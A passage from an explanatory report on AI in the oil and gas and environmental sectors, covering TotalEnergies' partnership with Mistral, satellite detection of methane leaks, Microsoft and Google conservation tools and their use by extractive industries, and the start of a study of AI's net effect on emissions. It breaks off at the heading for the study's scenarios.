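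Rivals could learn useful information about TotalEnergies' fields from a model trained on its data, so the company has a strong reason to forbid Mistral to sell such a model. But Mistral's engineers will also learn how to combine seismic data with well records, and they could use that experience for other customers unless the contract prevents it. Mistral already offers the whole energy sector what it calls "Physics AI", for uses "from reservoir simulation to transformer design". Its page also displays the logo of Moeve, a Spanish energy company that refines oil. Mistral may have developed this offer separately from its work with TotalEnergies.

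Who can use the program's results affects how far any extra production could spread. If only TotalEnergies can use them, the program mainly affects the company's own fields. SLB was more open about this in 2024, when its digital president, Rakesh Jaggi, said its work with TotalEnergies would bring new tools that "benefit the whole industry", JPT reported.

### Criticism in France and the case for European technology

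Early news reports of the 2026 agreement focused on the companies' plans. For example, the Agence France-Presse story *IA : TotalEnergies annonce un partenariat avec Mistral* (2026), published in Le Courrier du Vietnam, quotes Pouyanné but no critics. But French environmental groups have criticised TotalEnergies' climate record for years and have taken the company to court in cases that do not concern Mistral.

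In October 2025 a Paris court partly upheld a complaint by Greenpeace France, Notre Affaire à Tous and Friends of the Earth France. The court found that TotalEnergies and a subsidiary had used misleading commercial practices when they referred to their ambition to become carbon neutral, according to its summary, *Jugement Greenpeace, Les amis de la Terre et Notre Affaire à Tous* (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2025). The case was about marketing, but it also points to a weakness in Microsoft's 2022 rules, because TotalEnergies could probably have used the same ambition to meet the net zero condition in those rules.

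In June 2026, a group of claimants including the City of Paris announced another victory in a statement titled *TotalEnergies found liable for failing to fulfil its climate vigilance obligations* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). The statement concerns a French law that requires large companies to identify and prevent serious harm from their activities.

In *More Energy, Less Emissions* (March 2026), TotalEnergies calls oil and gas its "first growth pillar" and defends its investments by pointing to falling carbon intensity. It also reports that methane emissions from the sites it operates were 65% lower in 2025 than in 2020. That is a real reduction if the measurements are right, but it doesn't include the CO2 from burning the oil and gas that TotalEnergies sells.

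Both companies have emphasised European independence when discussing the Mistral agreements. In 2025 they cited "digital sovereignty" and planned to study which AI infrastructure TotalEnergies could adopt. In 2026 Pouyanné said the partnership would help build a strong European digital industry and support TotalEnergies' competitiveness. The argument is reasonable, because underground data are among an oil company's most valuable secrets, and a company that depends on American suppliers could lose access to their technology in a political dispute. A large customer also helps Mistral compete with much bigger American laboratories.

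The independence is incomplete, though. In May 2026 TotalEnergies announced Pangea 5, a €100 million supercomputer for seismic processing and AI. According to JPT, TotalEnergies is working on it with the American companies Dell and NVIDIA. If the Mistral models run on Pangea 5, TotalEnergies will still depend on American hardware, even though a European company helped make the software.

European independence is a reason to buy from Mistral whatever TotalEnergies uses the models for. It would have applied equally to a €100 million program for wind farms or carbon storage. Mistral also adapts models for EDF, the French state-owned electricity company, to use in nuclear power, and EDF's chief executive gives the same reason for choosing Mistral.

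Mistral promises energy companies that they can build AI on their underground data while keeping that data on systems they control. If TotalEnergies runs the finished models on such systems, Mistral may not see which fields it uses them on or what it sets them to maximise. Mistral therefore has its best chance to influence that objective now, while its engineers are helping to build the models.

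## Finding methane leaks with AI

Oil and gas companies can also use AI to find methane escaping from wells, tanks, pipelines and unlit flares. Satellites can now detect large leaks over much of the world, and AI models pick them out of the images. Repairing a leak is still up to the equipment's owner.

### Why methane matters

Over 20 years, a tonne of methane causes 81 to 86 times as much warming as a tonne of CO2. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (Batchu, Conserva and colleagues, 2026) attributes about a quarter of human-caused warming since the start of the industrial era to methane. Methane stays in the air for about nine years on average, whereas much of the CO2 people emit stays for centuries, so cutting methane emissions slows warming within years.

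Oil and gas produce about a fifth of the methane that comes from human activity. Farming produces more, but a large oil or gas leak often comes from one broken valve or unlit flare, so a single repair can stop a lot of methane. In November 2026, UN climate chief Simon Stiell said existing technology could eliminate 70% of the industry's methane emissions at low or no net cost, according to Xinhua's *COP31 summit mobilizes over 480 mln USD to curb methane, super pollutants* (2026).

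### From sunlight to a leak rate

Satellites find methane by measuring the sunlight it absorbs. The light passes down through the air, reflects off the ground and passes through the air again on its way to the instrument. Methane absorbs some infrared wavelengths strongly and lets most others through. For any one wavelength,

light observed = light expected without the leak × *e*⁻ᵏᵐ

where *m* is the amount of extra methane in the light's path and *k* is a measure of how strongly methane absorbs that wavelength. A dark roof dims nearly all wavelengths, but methane dims only some, so software can tell them apart by comparing many wavelengths at once. EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, records 285 wavelengths for each 60-metre square of ground. NASA built it to map minerals.

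The software estimates the extra methane over each square and turns the results into an image. Roads, solar panels and desert dunes can absorb light in a similar pattern, so they can look like methane in the image. A neural network separates the real plumes from this background, usually by segmentation, which marks each square as plume or not plume. The same technique labels faults in seismic images. Shape helps identify a real plume because it starts at a source and stretches downwind.

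Once the network has outlined a plume, analysts can estimate how fast the gas is leaking:

*Q* = *U* × *IME* / *L*

*Q* is the leak rate, and *U* is the effective wind speed, the speed at which the wind carries the plume. *IME* (integrated mass enhancement) is the total mass of excess methane in the plume, and *L* is the plume's length. Gas moving at speed *U* takes *L*/*U* seconds to travel that length, so the plume holds roughly that many seconds' worth of leaked gas.

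Suppose the wind speed is 3 metres a second and a plume 1,000 metres long contains 500 kg of excess methane. The gas takes about 333 seconds to travel the length of the plume, so the source is leaking 1.5 kg a second, or 5.4 tonnes an hour. The wind speed is often the least certain of these numbers, because it usually comes from a weather model. If the wind speed were 4 metres a second, the same image would mean a leak of 7.2 tonnes an hour.

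### How accurate the models are

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses AI to search for methane plumes in images from EMIT and two other instruments. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on 200 full EMIT images that contained 311 known plumes. It compared the system with a simple rule that flags every patch where the methane reading exceeds a fixed level.

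| Method | Plumes found, of 311 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level, no AI | 225 | 79,273 |
| One neural network (average of five) | 213 | 3,565 |
| Five networks with their outputs averaged | 207 | 1,501 |

UNEP uses the five networks together. They missed a third of the plumes, and only about one in eight of their detections was real. They would be far too unreliable for sending automatic alerts, but with them analysts have to check only eight or nine marks in each image instead of about 400.

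Many of the false alarms come from places unlike those in the training data. The networks learned mainly from areas around equipment that emits methane, while a full image may also include cities, rivers and mountains. Giving a network each image's location reduced the false alarms. Růžička and colleagues left the location out anyway, because a network could memorise the sites of old leaks and do worse in places where nobody had found one before.

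Google researchers and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built a newer model (Batchu et al.) that works from the full set of wavelengths instead of a finished methane image. They trained it on 3.6 million artificial plumes added to real EMIT images, because labelled examples of real leaks are scarce. The model found 84% of the plumes that NASA's experts had marked in 1,084 images. It also detected five of seven plumes that other researchers had released as a test. On artificial data it found 93% of the strongest plumes but only a third of the weakest, which correspond to leaks of roughly 125 to 250 kg an hour in a light wind.

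Users of a detection model can also choose whether to risk more false alarms or more missed leaks. *Plume Segmentation from MethaneSAT with Cross-Sensor Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Postprocessing* (2026) presents a model with two settings. The more sensitive setting found 21 of 22 reference plumes and raised eight false alarms. The paper recommends it for broad searches in which people check the results. It recommends the stricter setting for official reports, where a false accusation could do more harm than a missed leak.

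### MethaneSAT and Carbon Mapper

Methane satellites differ in how much ground they cover and how small a source they can detect. MethaneSAT measured the total emissions of oil and gas regions, including the many small leaks that other satellites miss. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, owned the $88 million satellite. MethaneSAT's funders included Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the government of New Zealand (Webb, 2025, *Satellite tracking oil and gas emissions goes dark*).

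Google joined the project in February 2024, almost four years after it promised to stop building custom AI for oil extraction. It agreed to process the satellite's data on its cloud and to train AI to recognise oil and gas equipment, such as storage tanks, in satellite photographs. Combining the satellite's data with the locations of this equipment would help link emissions to their likely sources.

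The satellite went into orbit that March, but its operators lost contact with it on 20 June 2025 and later learned that it had lost power. MethaneSAT said it would keep processing the data it had already received and help other missions use its software.

Over about a year, MethaneSAT measured methane emissions in 45 regions that account for half of the world's onshore oil and gas production. Total emissions were 50% higher than in two widely used inventories, which rely largely on engineering estimates. Emissions were three times the inventory figures in regions where gas made up at least a fifth of the energy produced, but 30% below them in regions that produced mostly oil.

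The Permian Basin, where ExxonMobil hoped Microsoft's tools would help with leaks as well as output, emitted about 408 tonnes of methane an hour. *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins* (Williams, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 303 to 516 tonnes. In part of the basin, New Mexico emitted less than half as much methane per unit of gas sold as Texas did. MethaneSAT attributes the difference to New Mexico's stricter rules. That is plausible, though equipment age and pipeline access also affect leakage, and the satellite's owner campaigns for such rules.

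Carbon Mapper, a non-profit organisation, looks for individual methane sources. Its first satellite, Tanager-1, developed with the satellite company Planet, shows details about 30 metres across, enough to trace a large plume to a particular site. Tanager-2 had just gone into orbit when Schmeisser and Gordon (2026) wrote *The More We Look, the More We Find* in November. They point out that better detection may raise estimates of total emissions. A rise in known leaks therefore doesn't necessarily mean that companies are leaking more.

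The two kinds of satellite work well together. Williams and colleagues used sources that Carbon Mapper had detected at least three times to help work out how much of MethaneSAT's total came from oil and gas rather than from farms or landfills.

A later image can also show whether a leak has stopped. Since January 2026 a JPL system has searched each day's EMIT images automatically. On 24 February it found a very large leak in an image from 21 February, according to *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026). A Tanager satellite detected no plume there on 27 February. Somebody may have repaired the leak in those six days, or it may have been a short release that ended by itself.

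### From an alert to a repair

In 2023, UNEP's International Methane Emissions Observatory launched the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which sends free alerts to governments and companies to try to get those responsible for leaks to act. MARS now draws on 35 satellite instruments, according to Baker's *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023*.

At least two analysts check every plume the AI flags, using the wind direction, older images of the site and maps of nearby equipment. A third analyst has to agree before UNEP notifies anyone. In its first 11 months, the AI system processed about 25,000 images, analysts confirmed 2,851 leaks, and UNEP sent 834 notifications.

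One leak was at the Zaggut station in Libya's Waha oil field, where wind had blown out a flare and unburned methane was escaping. The AI flagged the plume and UNEP notified the operator, which relit the flare on 6 June 2025. Flaring turns the methane into CO2, which does much less harm, but it still wastes the fuel.

In Oman, satellites detected plumes on 2 February 2025. Crews traced them to a faulty valve and a leaking pipe and repaired both within 48 hours of receiving the alert. But UNEP cannot credit AI with all such repairs. The Libyan repair is the only one that Růžička and colleagues say their models certainly made possible. In the other cases they describe, they ran the models on old images to check whether the plumes had disappeared.

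By November 2026 UNEP had confirmed that 46 major sources in 13 countries had stopped or cut their emissions. It compared the effect to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). The five newest cases account for 125,000 tonnes of methane, which UNEP equates to almost 2.5 million cars. At that rate, 26 million cars would equal about 1.3 million tonnes.

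This is close to the amount the sources had emitted before they stopped. Baker estimates that the first 41 had emitted 1.2 million tonnes since early 2023. The comparison with cars therefore seems to describe how much methane had leaked, not how much the repairs have prevented. The amount prevented depends on how long each leak would otherwise have continued. It could be very large for a leak in Algeria that had lasted for decades before an alert led to its repair, and small for a flare that the operator would have relit the next day.

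### Most alerts get no response

In June 2026, UNEP (2026) reported that only 13% of its alerts receive a response. It had sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries. A response means only that someone investigated the alert and sent information back, so the share that leads to a repair is probably lower. The 46 confirmed cases equal less than 1% of the number of alerts, but several alerts can concern the same source, and some companies may make repairs without telling UNEP.

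Bonasia (2025) reports in *Fossils’ response to methane leaks improves too slowly* that the response rate rose from 1% to 12% in the year to October 2025. It then barely changed for eight months. UNEP now wants countries to reach 80% by 2030, and only ten had done so by June. With money from Bloomberg Philanthropies, it will train officials to interpret alerts and work more closely with national oil companies. The International Energy Agency and UNEP have also written a guide for governments, *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*.

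A better detection model could send more alerts to a company that already ignores them. UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, said in the agency's announcement that with data this good, inaction "is not an oversight — it is a choice".

Governments can make methane leaks expensive for companies, but some are weakening or delaying their rules. In October 2026 President Donald Trump said at a rally in Texas that he was terminating the methane regulations introduced under Joe Biden. A few days earlier, a satellite had found a large plume from oil and gas wells nearby, according to *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026). The US Environmental Protection Agency was also about to drop penalties for the largest leaks, and the European Union was preparing to delay methane rules that cover imported fuel.

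Even if every one of these alerts led to a fix, most methane emissions would continue. Stefan Schwietzke, a scientist at UNEP's observatory, told Eos that the very large sources satellites track in detail account for a minority of the world's total. In parts of eight American oil and gas basins, MethaneSAT measurements showed that areas with less than 7% of production released 40% of the methane. Many of the wells there produce little, so their owners have less money for repairs and would save less gas by making them.

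### Why an oil company may want the same tool

A company that captures leaking gas can sell it. A hypothetical leak of 5.4 tonnes an hour would waste about 130 tonnes of methane a day, worth about $20,000 at an assumed price of $3 per million British thermal units. Health Policy Watch reports that UNEP found many measures to cut methane emissions in the fossil fuel industry are profitable for this reason.

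Repairing a leak pays for itself only if the company can get the saved gas to a buyer, which helps explain why companies ignore alerts. In fields that mainly produce oil, gas is often a by-product, and there may be no pipeline with room for it. Building one can cost far more than mending a valve, and the company may earn more by spending the money on another oil well.

Some gas buyers are also starting to set limits on leakage, which could give producers a reason to measure it even where the lost gas is worth little. In the Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter, an industry agreement, 56 companies have promised near-zero methane emissions by 2030, with a goal of losing no more than 0.2% of the gas they sell. None of the regions that MethaneSAT measured met that goal, and losses ranged from about 0.6% to more than 20%.

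A separate UNEP partnership asks companies to report their methane emissions and move towards real measurements. Its 164 members produce about 43% of the world's oil and gas, according to EcoPortal's *El PNUMA anuncia en la COP31 el bloqueo de 46 grandes fuentes* (2026). A company with such commitments can use AI to find leaks before a satellite does, and can use the results to show buyers that its gas is cleaner than a competitor's.

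### The dispute over helping producers cut leaks

This commercial value is also a basis for criticizing the technology. If leak detection makes oil and gas more profitable, or easier to defend in public, it may help companies keep extracting them. The policy expert whom Schön and colleagues interviewed had the same worry about the industry's use of AI in general.

Governments can use methane monitoring in the same way. In UNEP's June announcement, Brazil's energy minister praised satellite monitoring and said Brazil was becoming one of the main oil producers and extracting its oil sustainably. According to the minister, exploration and production cause less than 1% of the country's greenhouse gas emissions. That figure leaves out the CO2 from burning the oil, which better leak detection would not reduce.

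The main argument for fixing leaks is that less methane means less warming, whatever happens to production. Andersen calls methane cuts an "emergency brake" on warming. Burning a tonne of captured methane releases about 2.75 tonnes of CO2, while the same tonne leaked would cause as much warming over 20 years as more than 80 tonnes of CO2. A repair therefore does much more good than harm, even if the company sells all the gas it saves and none of it replaces other fuel.

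Leak controls do not always help producers. Trump said that ending the methane rules would add 210 million barrels of oil, which implies that the rules were limiting production. The figure comes from a campaign speech, but some wells would probably not be worth running if their owners had to control leaks. So although a tool for finding leaks can lower a company's costs, requiring the company to fix those leaks can raise its costs.

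The climate effect is harder to judge when a company cuts leaks and expands production at the same time. Burning the extra oil that ExxonMobil hoped for in the Permian would release up to 7.8 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Over 20 years, preventing about 93,000 tonnes of methane emissions a year, only 2.6% of the whole basin's methane emissions, would cancel the warming from that CO2. Over 100 years, a tonne of methane causes about 28 times as much warming as a tonne of CO2, so the cut would need to be about 280,000 tonnes a year, or 8% of the basin's methane emissions.

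Those reductions look achievable, but they do not make the extra oil harmless. The benefit of avoiding a methane leak fades within a few decades, while much of the CO2 from burning the oil stays in the air. ExxonMobil could repair the same leaks without producing the extra oil, which would be better for the climate than doing both.

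## AI for conservation and environmental monitoring

Microsoft and Google also support AI that maps forests and farmland or finds animals in photographs, and they give much of it away. A company can choose which projects receive its grants, but it usually lets whoever downloads its free data or models decide how to use them, and those users could include oil and mining companies.

### AI for Earth

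Microsoft started AI for Earth in mid-2017 to give environmental projects access to its cloud and AI, and that December it committed $50 million over five years (*AI for Earth can be a game-changer for our planet*, 2017). Microsoft chose four fields (climate, water, agriculture and biodiversity) and decided which applicants to support, while the grantees designed their own projects. It therefore had more say over the purpose of these tools than at XTO, where the customer designed the system.

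Microsoft also hoped some of the work would become a business. It planned to give more support to the most promising projects, help them sell their services, and build some of the advances into its own products.

In a later sustainability report, Microsoft counted more than 850 grants to organisations in 110 countries. Splitting the whole $50 million equally among 850 grants would give about $59,000 each. The number of grants doesn't measure how much the projects achieved.

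That money pays for little when a project has to collect its own training data. In a presentation on AI for Earth, Microsoft gave an example in which labelling 2% of an area for a single point in time took ten months and cost $1.3 million. At that rate, the other 98% would take about 41 years and cost $63.7 million, more than the programme's five-year budget. A model that can learn from the labelled part and map the rest is therefore very useful to conservation groups.

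Microsoft does not seem to have announced an end to AI for Earth, but the name has largely disappeared. The *AI for Earth* index on Microsoft's policy blog lists almost no posts after September 2020. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab now supports similar projects, though its work is not limited to the environment. In Microsoft's *Investing in Washington state changemakers* (2025), the lab promised $5 million over two years to 20 organisations in the state. The lab belongs to Microsoft's philanthropic arm, separate from its product groups, and makes the awards in Azure credits, according to GeekWire.

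### The Planetary Computer

Microsoft launched the Planetary Computer in 2020, the year it pledged to become carbon negative. It is a free online collection of satellite images, weather records and other environmental data, with tools for searching them. A researcher can request every image that one satellite took of Wyoming in 2022 without learning how the satellite's operator names its files. By November 2025 the collection held more than 140 datasets and 50 petabytes, and users accessed it billions of times a month, according to OSGeo's *Microsoft’s Planetary Computer* (2025). One program can make millions of requests, so this figure is a poor guide to how many people use it.

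From April 2021, Microsoft's Planetary Computer Hub also let people working on sustainability analyse the data on Microsoft's machines for free, according to Wynn and Dockstader on the blog of the mapping software company Esri. Microsoft closed the Hub on 6 June 2024, citing tighter security requirements, the University of Twente reported. The data are still free, but users now have to find their own computing power, which is probably harder for a small conservation group than for a large company.

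Microsoft has since introduced a paid version, Planetary Computer Pro, where organisations can store and analyse their private satellite and drone data. It charges for storage, operations and computing time, according to Microsoft's *Planetary Computer Pro*. In *Today is my last day leading Microsoft's Planetary Computer*, Sánchez-Andrade Nuño had already called the free platform a "profitable business opportunity" and argued that its open design "creates a natural anchor for commercial services".

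The best-documented results are maps. Space Intelligence, which supplies data on forest cover and forest carbon, mapped 3 billion hectares in more than 50 countries in one year, about a fifth of the world's land. Microsoft (2026) says its cloud and the Planetary Computer cut the company's mapping time by 75%. Microsoft also says another customer, Impact Observatory, used 1,000 virtual machines to map the world's land use in less than a week. Microsoft has an interest in publicising such successes, and neither account includes a figure for forest saved.

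### AlphaEarth Foundations

In July 2025 Google DeepMind released a dataset that describes nearly all of the world's land in squares 10 metres across, with 64 numbers per square for each year from 2017 to 2024. The model that produced the numbers, AlphaEarth Foundations, is meant to help people make maps when they have few labelled examples. Someone who knows what grows in a few hundred places can use the numbers to map the rest of a country.

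*AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on satellite photographs, radar, laser measurements of height, climate records and other data. During training, one part of the network compresses the records for a place and period into 64 numbers, and another part estimates from those numbers what the different instruments measured. As training reduces the errors in these estimates, the 64 numbers come to hold more useful information about the place. The model also learns to match places with Wikipedia articles about them and with records of species seen there.

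Together, the numbers in an AlphaEarth embedding contain a lot of ordinary environmental information, although no single number stands for "forest" or "rainfall". *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) summarises an analysis of the continental United States in which researchers tried to recover 26 environmental variables from these numbers. For 14 of the variables, the numbers explained more than 90% of the variation from place to place.

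Suppose a forestry official wants to find oil palm plantations. The official marks a few hundred squares that contain plantations and a few hundred that do not. A simple program then compares the 64 numbers of every other square, *a*, with those of each marked square, *b*:

similarity = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*₆₄*b*₆₄

The model scales each set of numbers so that comparing two of them gives a score between −1 and 1, where 1 means the two descriptions are identical. The program gives each square the label of the marked square it most resembles. The official can then compare the resulting map with a register of permits and send someone to inspect plantations without a permit.

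DeepMind decided what the model would learn, but the official's labels determine what the map shows. With different labels, the same numbers could be used to map wetlands or crops.

Brown and colleagues tested AlphaEarth on 15 mapping tasks, such as telling crops apart and estimating how much water evaporates from land. With the largest training sets, usually a few hundred examples of each class, its errors were on average 23.9% smaller than those of the best alternative for each task. The advantage fell to 10.4% with ten examples of each class and to about 4% with one. These reductions are relative, so if the best alternative mislabelled 20% of squares, a model with 23.9% less error would still mislabel about 15%, which is too many for an official to fine a landowner based on the map alone.

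The published dataset also has only one description per year. An official can use it to see where forest disappeared between 2023 and 2024, but not to stop clearing in progress. The model can summarise shorter periods, but the free data doesn't include those summaries.

Google DeepMind (2025) had more than 50 organisations test the AlphaEarth Foundations dataset before its release. They included the mapping projects MapBiomas and the Global Ecosystems Atlas, according to GIM International's *Google introduces AlphaEarth Foundations to advance global environmental mapping*. DeepMind reports its partners can make maps faster and more accurately. Google funded the model's development and released the data under an open licence, but does not appear to have published the cost.

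### Finding animals in camera-trap photographs

Biologists use camera traps, which take pictures when something moves or gives off heat in front of them, to learn where animals live and when they are active. A typical project collects millions of photographs, most of them empty because something like a windblown branch triggered the camera. Microsoft researchers built MegaDetector to sort these photographs.

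The model takes a single photograph, draws a box around each animal, person or vehicle, and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. It was trained on a large collection of labelled pictures from many regions, and it does not identify species. Users choose the lowest score they will accept, and Microsoft's *MegaDetector*, a guide to the current version, suggests 0.15 to 0.3 for animals. With a lower limit, the model finds more animals but also mistakes more bushes and patches of light for animals.

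The usual measure of missed animals is recall:

recall = animals found ÷ animals present

The most accurate version Microsoft lists has a recall of 82.9% on the company's own test data. At that rate, it would miss about 17,000 animals in a project with 100,000 photographs that each show one animal. A much smaller version, which can run on a laptop, has a recall of 76.8%. The model works best on large mammals in open country and has trouble with small animals and reptiles.

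The model can miss an animal in one photograph and still detect its visit, because cameras often take several pictures in a row. If the model had an independent 17% chance of missing the animal in each of three pictures, it would miss all three 0.5% of the time. In practice the risk is higher, since a lizard that is hard to see in the first picture will probably be hard to see in the others.

A ranger can finish the records sooner by using MegaDetector's results to skip the empty photographs and look only at those with boxes. A second model, such as Google's SpeciesNet, can suggest the species, which the ranger then checks. The finished records might show that deer avoid a trail at weekends, and the park could close the trail during the breeding season.

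Camera traps also photograph people, which raises privacy questions. Vrain and Wilson (2026), in *Data concerns undermine AI applications for climate*, surveyed 2,078 people in the United Kingdom about climate-friendly services such as smart thermostats. Emphasising that AI collected personal data made people slightly less willing to use the services overall. These results may not apply to camera traps, because a hiker who passes one has less choice than someone buying a thermostat. MegaDetector can help projects find pictures of people and delete them or restrict access. Satellite descriptions of 10-metre squares raise much less concern because they do not show individuals.

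Microsoft counts more than 80 organisations that use MegaDetector, including Parks Canada and the US Fish and Wildlife Service. The true number is probably higher. Dan Morris, who developed the early versions at Microsoft, has left the company, and a separate line of newer models now exists outside it. These models are free to download, and the MegaDetector user guide for them says the developers "don't know who's using it unless you contact us".

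### Whether the maps and photographs protect anything

Most published results for these projects measure outputs, such as hectares mapped or hours saved, rather than outcomes, such as forest still standing or animals that survived because somebody used those outputs. UNEP can at least count methane leaks that stopped after its alerts, but Microsoft and Google do not appear to have published a comparable count for the Planetary Computer, AlphaEarth or MegaDetector.

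Conservation outcomes are harder to measure than output. A forest may survive because a map led inspectors to an illegal road, or because the price of palm oil fell. To separate these causes, a government could give new maps to a randomly chosen half of its forest districts and compare tree loss between the two halves a few years later. Both halves would need the same number of inspectors, or the comparison would also measure the effect of extra staff.

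Even a very accurate map might make no difference in such a trial if the inspectors had no vehicles or the courts never punished illegal clearing. Sorting photographs faster can have a more certain benefit, because it frees biologists' time whatever the park decides. How much that helps wildlife depends on how they use the time.

### Use by mining and oil companies

In *Using AI for Review of Automated Remote Wildlife Camera Data*, Shamseddini, Thideman and Thideman (2024) describe how their environmental consultancy used MegaDetector to review wildlife camera data for a client with a mining project. The cameras recorded where caribou fed on lichen and how large mammals moved along trails. The client needed this information to reduce the effect of exploration on wildlife and to plan the project.

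The consultancy ran MegaDetector on 24,595 photographs, and a person checked the same set. The model was about six times faster, taking five and a half hours instead of 34 at the reported speeds. It made no mistakes, but the scoring was generous, since a series of photographs counted as correct if the model got at least one right. Large mammals such as caribou are also the animals it finds most easily.

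The tool still served wildlife protection here, and the caribou may have benefited. But the mining company also got a cheaper way to do environmental work that its project needed. Shamseddini and colleagues do not report whether the findings changed the company's plans. They also give no indication that Microsoft had, or needed to have, any part in the decision to use the model.

The closest evidence for AlphaEarth is a research test. In *Subsurface Property Mapping using Google AlphaEarth Foundations*, Nakata, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California used it to estimate temperatures up to 6 kilometres underground. Satellites can't measure these temperatures directly, but surface features such as landforms and vegetation can give clues to the rock and heat below. The researchers trained a neural network on AlphaEarth's numbers and temperatures from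 more than 400,000 borehole locations. The network's typical error was about 6°C.

Nakata and colleagues write that temperature maps can guide geothermal projects, improve oil and gas production and help choose sites for storing CO2. However, rock gets hotter with depth almost everywhere, so depth alone may account for much of the network's accuracy. The researchers also stress that the network needs testing in places far from its training data. An oil company would learn more about a reservoir's location from a seismic survey, and temperature is only one of the things it needs to know.

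There seems to be no public evidence that an oil company has used AlphaEarth to look for fossil fuels. The open licence would permit it, and Google's 2020 promise about custom AI would not rule it out.

*Cloud-Native Geospatial* (Adili and Augspurger, 2024), a Microsoft presentation on the company's Planetary Computer, includes "Hydrocarbons" and "Minerals" in a list of natural resources alongside "Biodiversity". The list shows that Microsoft had the oil, gas and mining industries in mind, but not that any company in them used the platform's data. Users can get the data free and anonymously, so Microsoft may not know whether any did.

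In its announcement of the paid version, Microsoft wrote that energy companies use satellite and similar data to check the condition of their infrastructure and plan maintenance. It named no companies and did not say whether any used the Planetary Computer. "Energy companies" could mean electricity firms inspecting power lines as well as oil firms inspecting pipelines. Commodity traders could use the Planetary Computer just as easily under these terms, for example to forecast harvests from satellite data, but that use is not documented either.

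### Grants and oil contracts

The public figures for donated technology are small beside those for oil contracts, but they measure different things.

| Item | Total | Average per year | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Earth, from 2017 | $50 million over five years | $10 million | Microsoft's planned support |
| AI for Good Lab awards in Washington state, from 2025 | $5 million over two years | $2.5 million | Azure credits for many kinds of project |
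| Google's oil and gas customers, 2019 | $65 million in one year | $65 million | Google's revenue, before its costs |
| ADNOC's ENERGYai contract, from 2025 | $340 million over three years | $113 million | Payment to AIQ; Microsoft's share is unknown |

Cloud-credit grants probably cost Microsoft less than their stated value, because it charges customers more than it spends on running the computers. Revenue from oil companies also overstates a supplier's gain, since the supplier has to pay for staff and equipment. A fair comparison would set the cost of the grants against the profit on the oil contracts, but Microsoft publishes neither figure.

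Microsoft has also cited a commitment of $115 million over five years, but that included programmes for people with disabilities and humanitarian aid. The $50 million figure for AI for Earth may leave out much of the cost of the Planetary Computer. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing 50 petabytes would cost about $12 million a year, more than the programme's average annual budget.

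The price of Microsoft's deal with ExxonMobil is secret, so any figure for Microsoft's oil revenue is a guess. If Microsoft received a tenth of BloombergNEF's 2020 estimate of $2.5 billion for the whole industry, it earned $250 million, about 11 times the combined yearly cost of AI for Earth and the assumed storage bill. Its real share was probably larger, since the 2022 study found that it held nearly 60% of the industry's cloud contracts, although its share of revenue may differ from its share of contracts.

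Google's figures are even harder to compare. The company earned $65 million from oil and gas in 2019, six years before it released AlphaEarth, and it has not published its recent oil revenue or the model's cost.

Spending is also a poor guide to how useful a tool is. The version of MegaDetector that runs on a laptop costs a park almost nothing to use, while a $340 million system may perform worse than its buyer hoped. But budgets affect how much engineering help each side gets. ADNOC can pay a supplier to adapt its agents to thousands of wells, whereas a conservation group with a $59,000 grant has to do most of that work itself.

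## Estimates of AI's net effect on emissions

An estimate published in npj Climate Action in August 2026 put the net increase in global CO2 emissions at 0.47 to 1.8 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) a year when fossil fuel and renewable energy companies both use AI. In 2025 the same journal had published an estimate that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 gigatonnes a year by 2035. The two results conflict less than they seem to because the earlier one leaves out the extra oil and gas that AI helps companies extract.

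*AI's fossil fuel applications enable more emissions than its renewables applications avoid* (2026) is a study by Will Alpine, Holly Alpine, Nathan Geldner and Maksym Chepeliev. The Alpines left Microsoft over its oil contracts and run the Enabled Emissions Campaign, so they campaign on the subject they studied. Geldner is an independent researcher. Chepeliev is a Purdue University economist who works on the economic model the study uses, according to Roberts (2026) in *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse*.

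There was little earlier research to build on. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, a review published in February 2026, found many studies of how AI affects companies' environmental performance but none that explicitly assessed whether AI may reinforce high-emission industries such as fossil fuels.

### How the model works

Atkin (2026) reports in *AI's climate problem is worse than we thought* that the four researchers first collected evidence of how much AI helps fossil fuel and renewable energy companies produce more efficiently. They turned this evidence into "productivity shocks", or assumed improvements in an industry's efficiency, and fed them into a model of the world economy. According to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*, they considered levels of AI use from none to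 heavy and adjusted the results to fit the International Energy Agency's projections for 2035.

Models of this kind usually divide the economy into industries that buy from one another and sell to households. Prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. Researchers then change one thing, let prices adjust again, and compare the two results.

If AI lets oil companies produce a barrel with less labour and equipment, their costs fall and competition pushes the price down. Drivers and factories buy more oil, and some oil that was too expensive to extract becomes profitable. Buyers also switch between fuels. If gas becomes cheaper, for example, a power company may burn less coal, which lowers emissions, or put off building a wind farm, which raises them. The model calculates emissions by multiplying the amount of each fuel people burn by the CO2 it releases per unit.

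For a single fuel, and a fairly small change in cost, the effect on output is roughly

rise in output = fall in cost × (*s* × *d*) ÷ (*s* + *d*)

where *s* is the percentage by which producers expand when their price rises 1% relative to their costs, and *d* is the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls 1%. If *s* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.4 (invented values), a 10% fall in costs lowers the price by 6% and raises output by 2.4%. The full model solves many such equations together, so it can also follow the effects from one industry to the next.

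### The 64 scenarios

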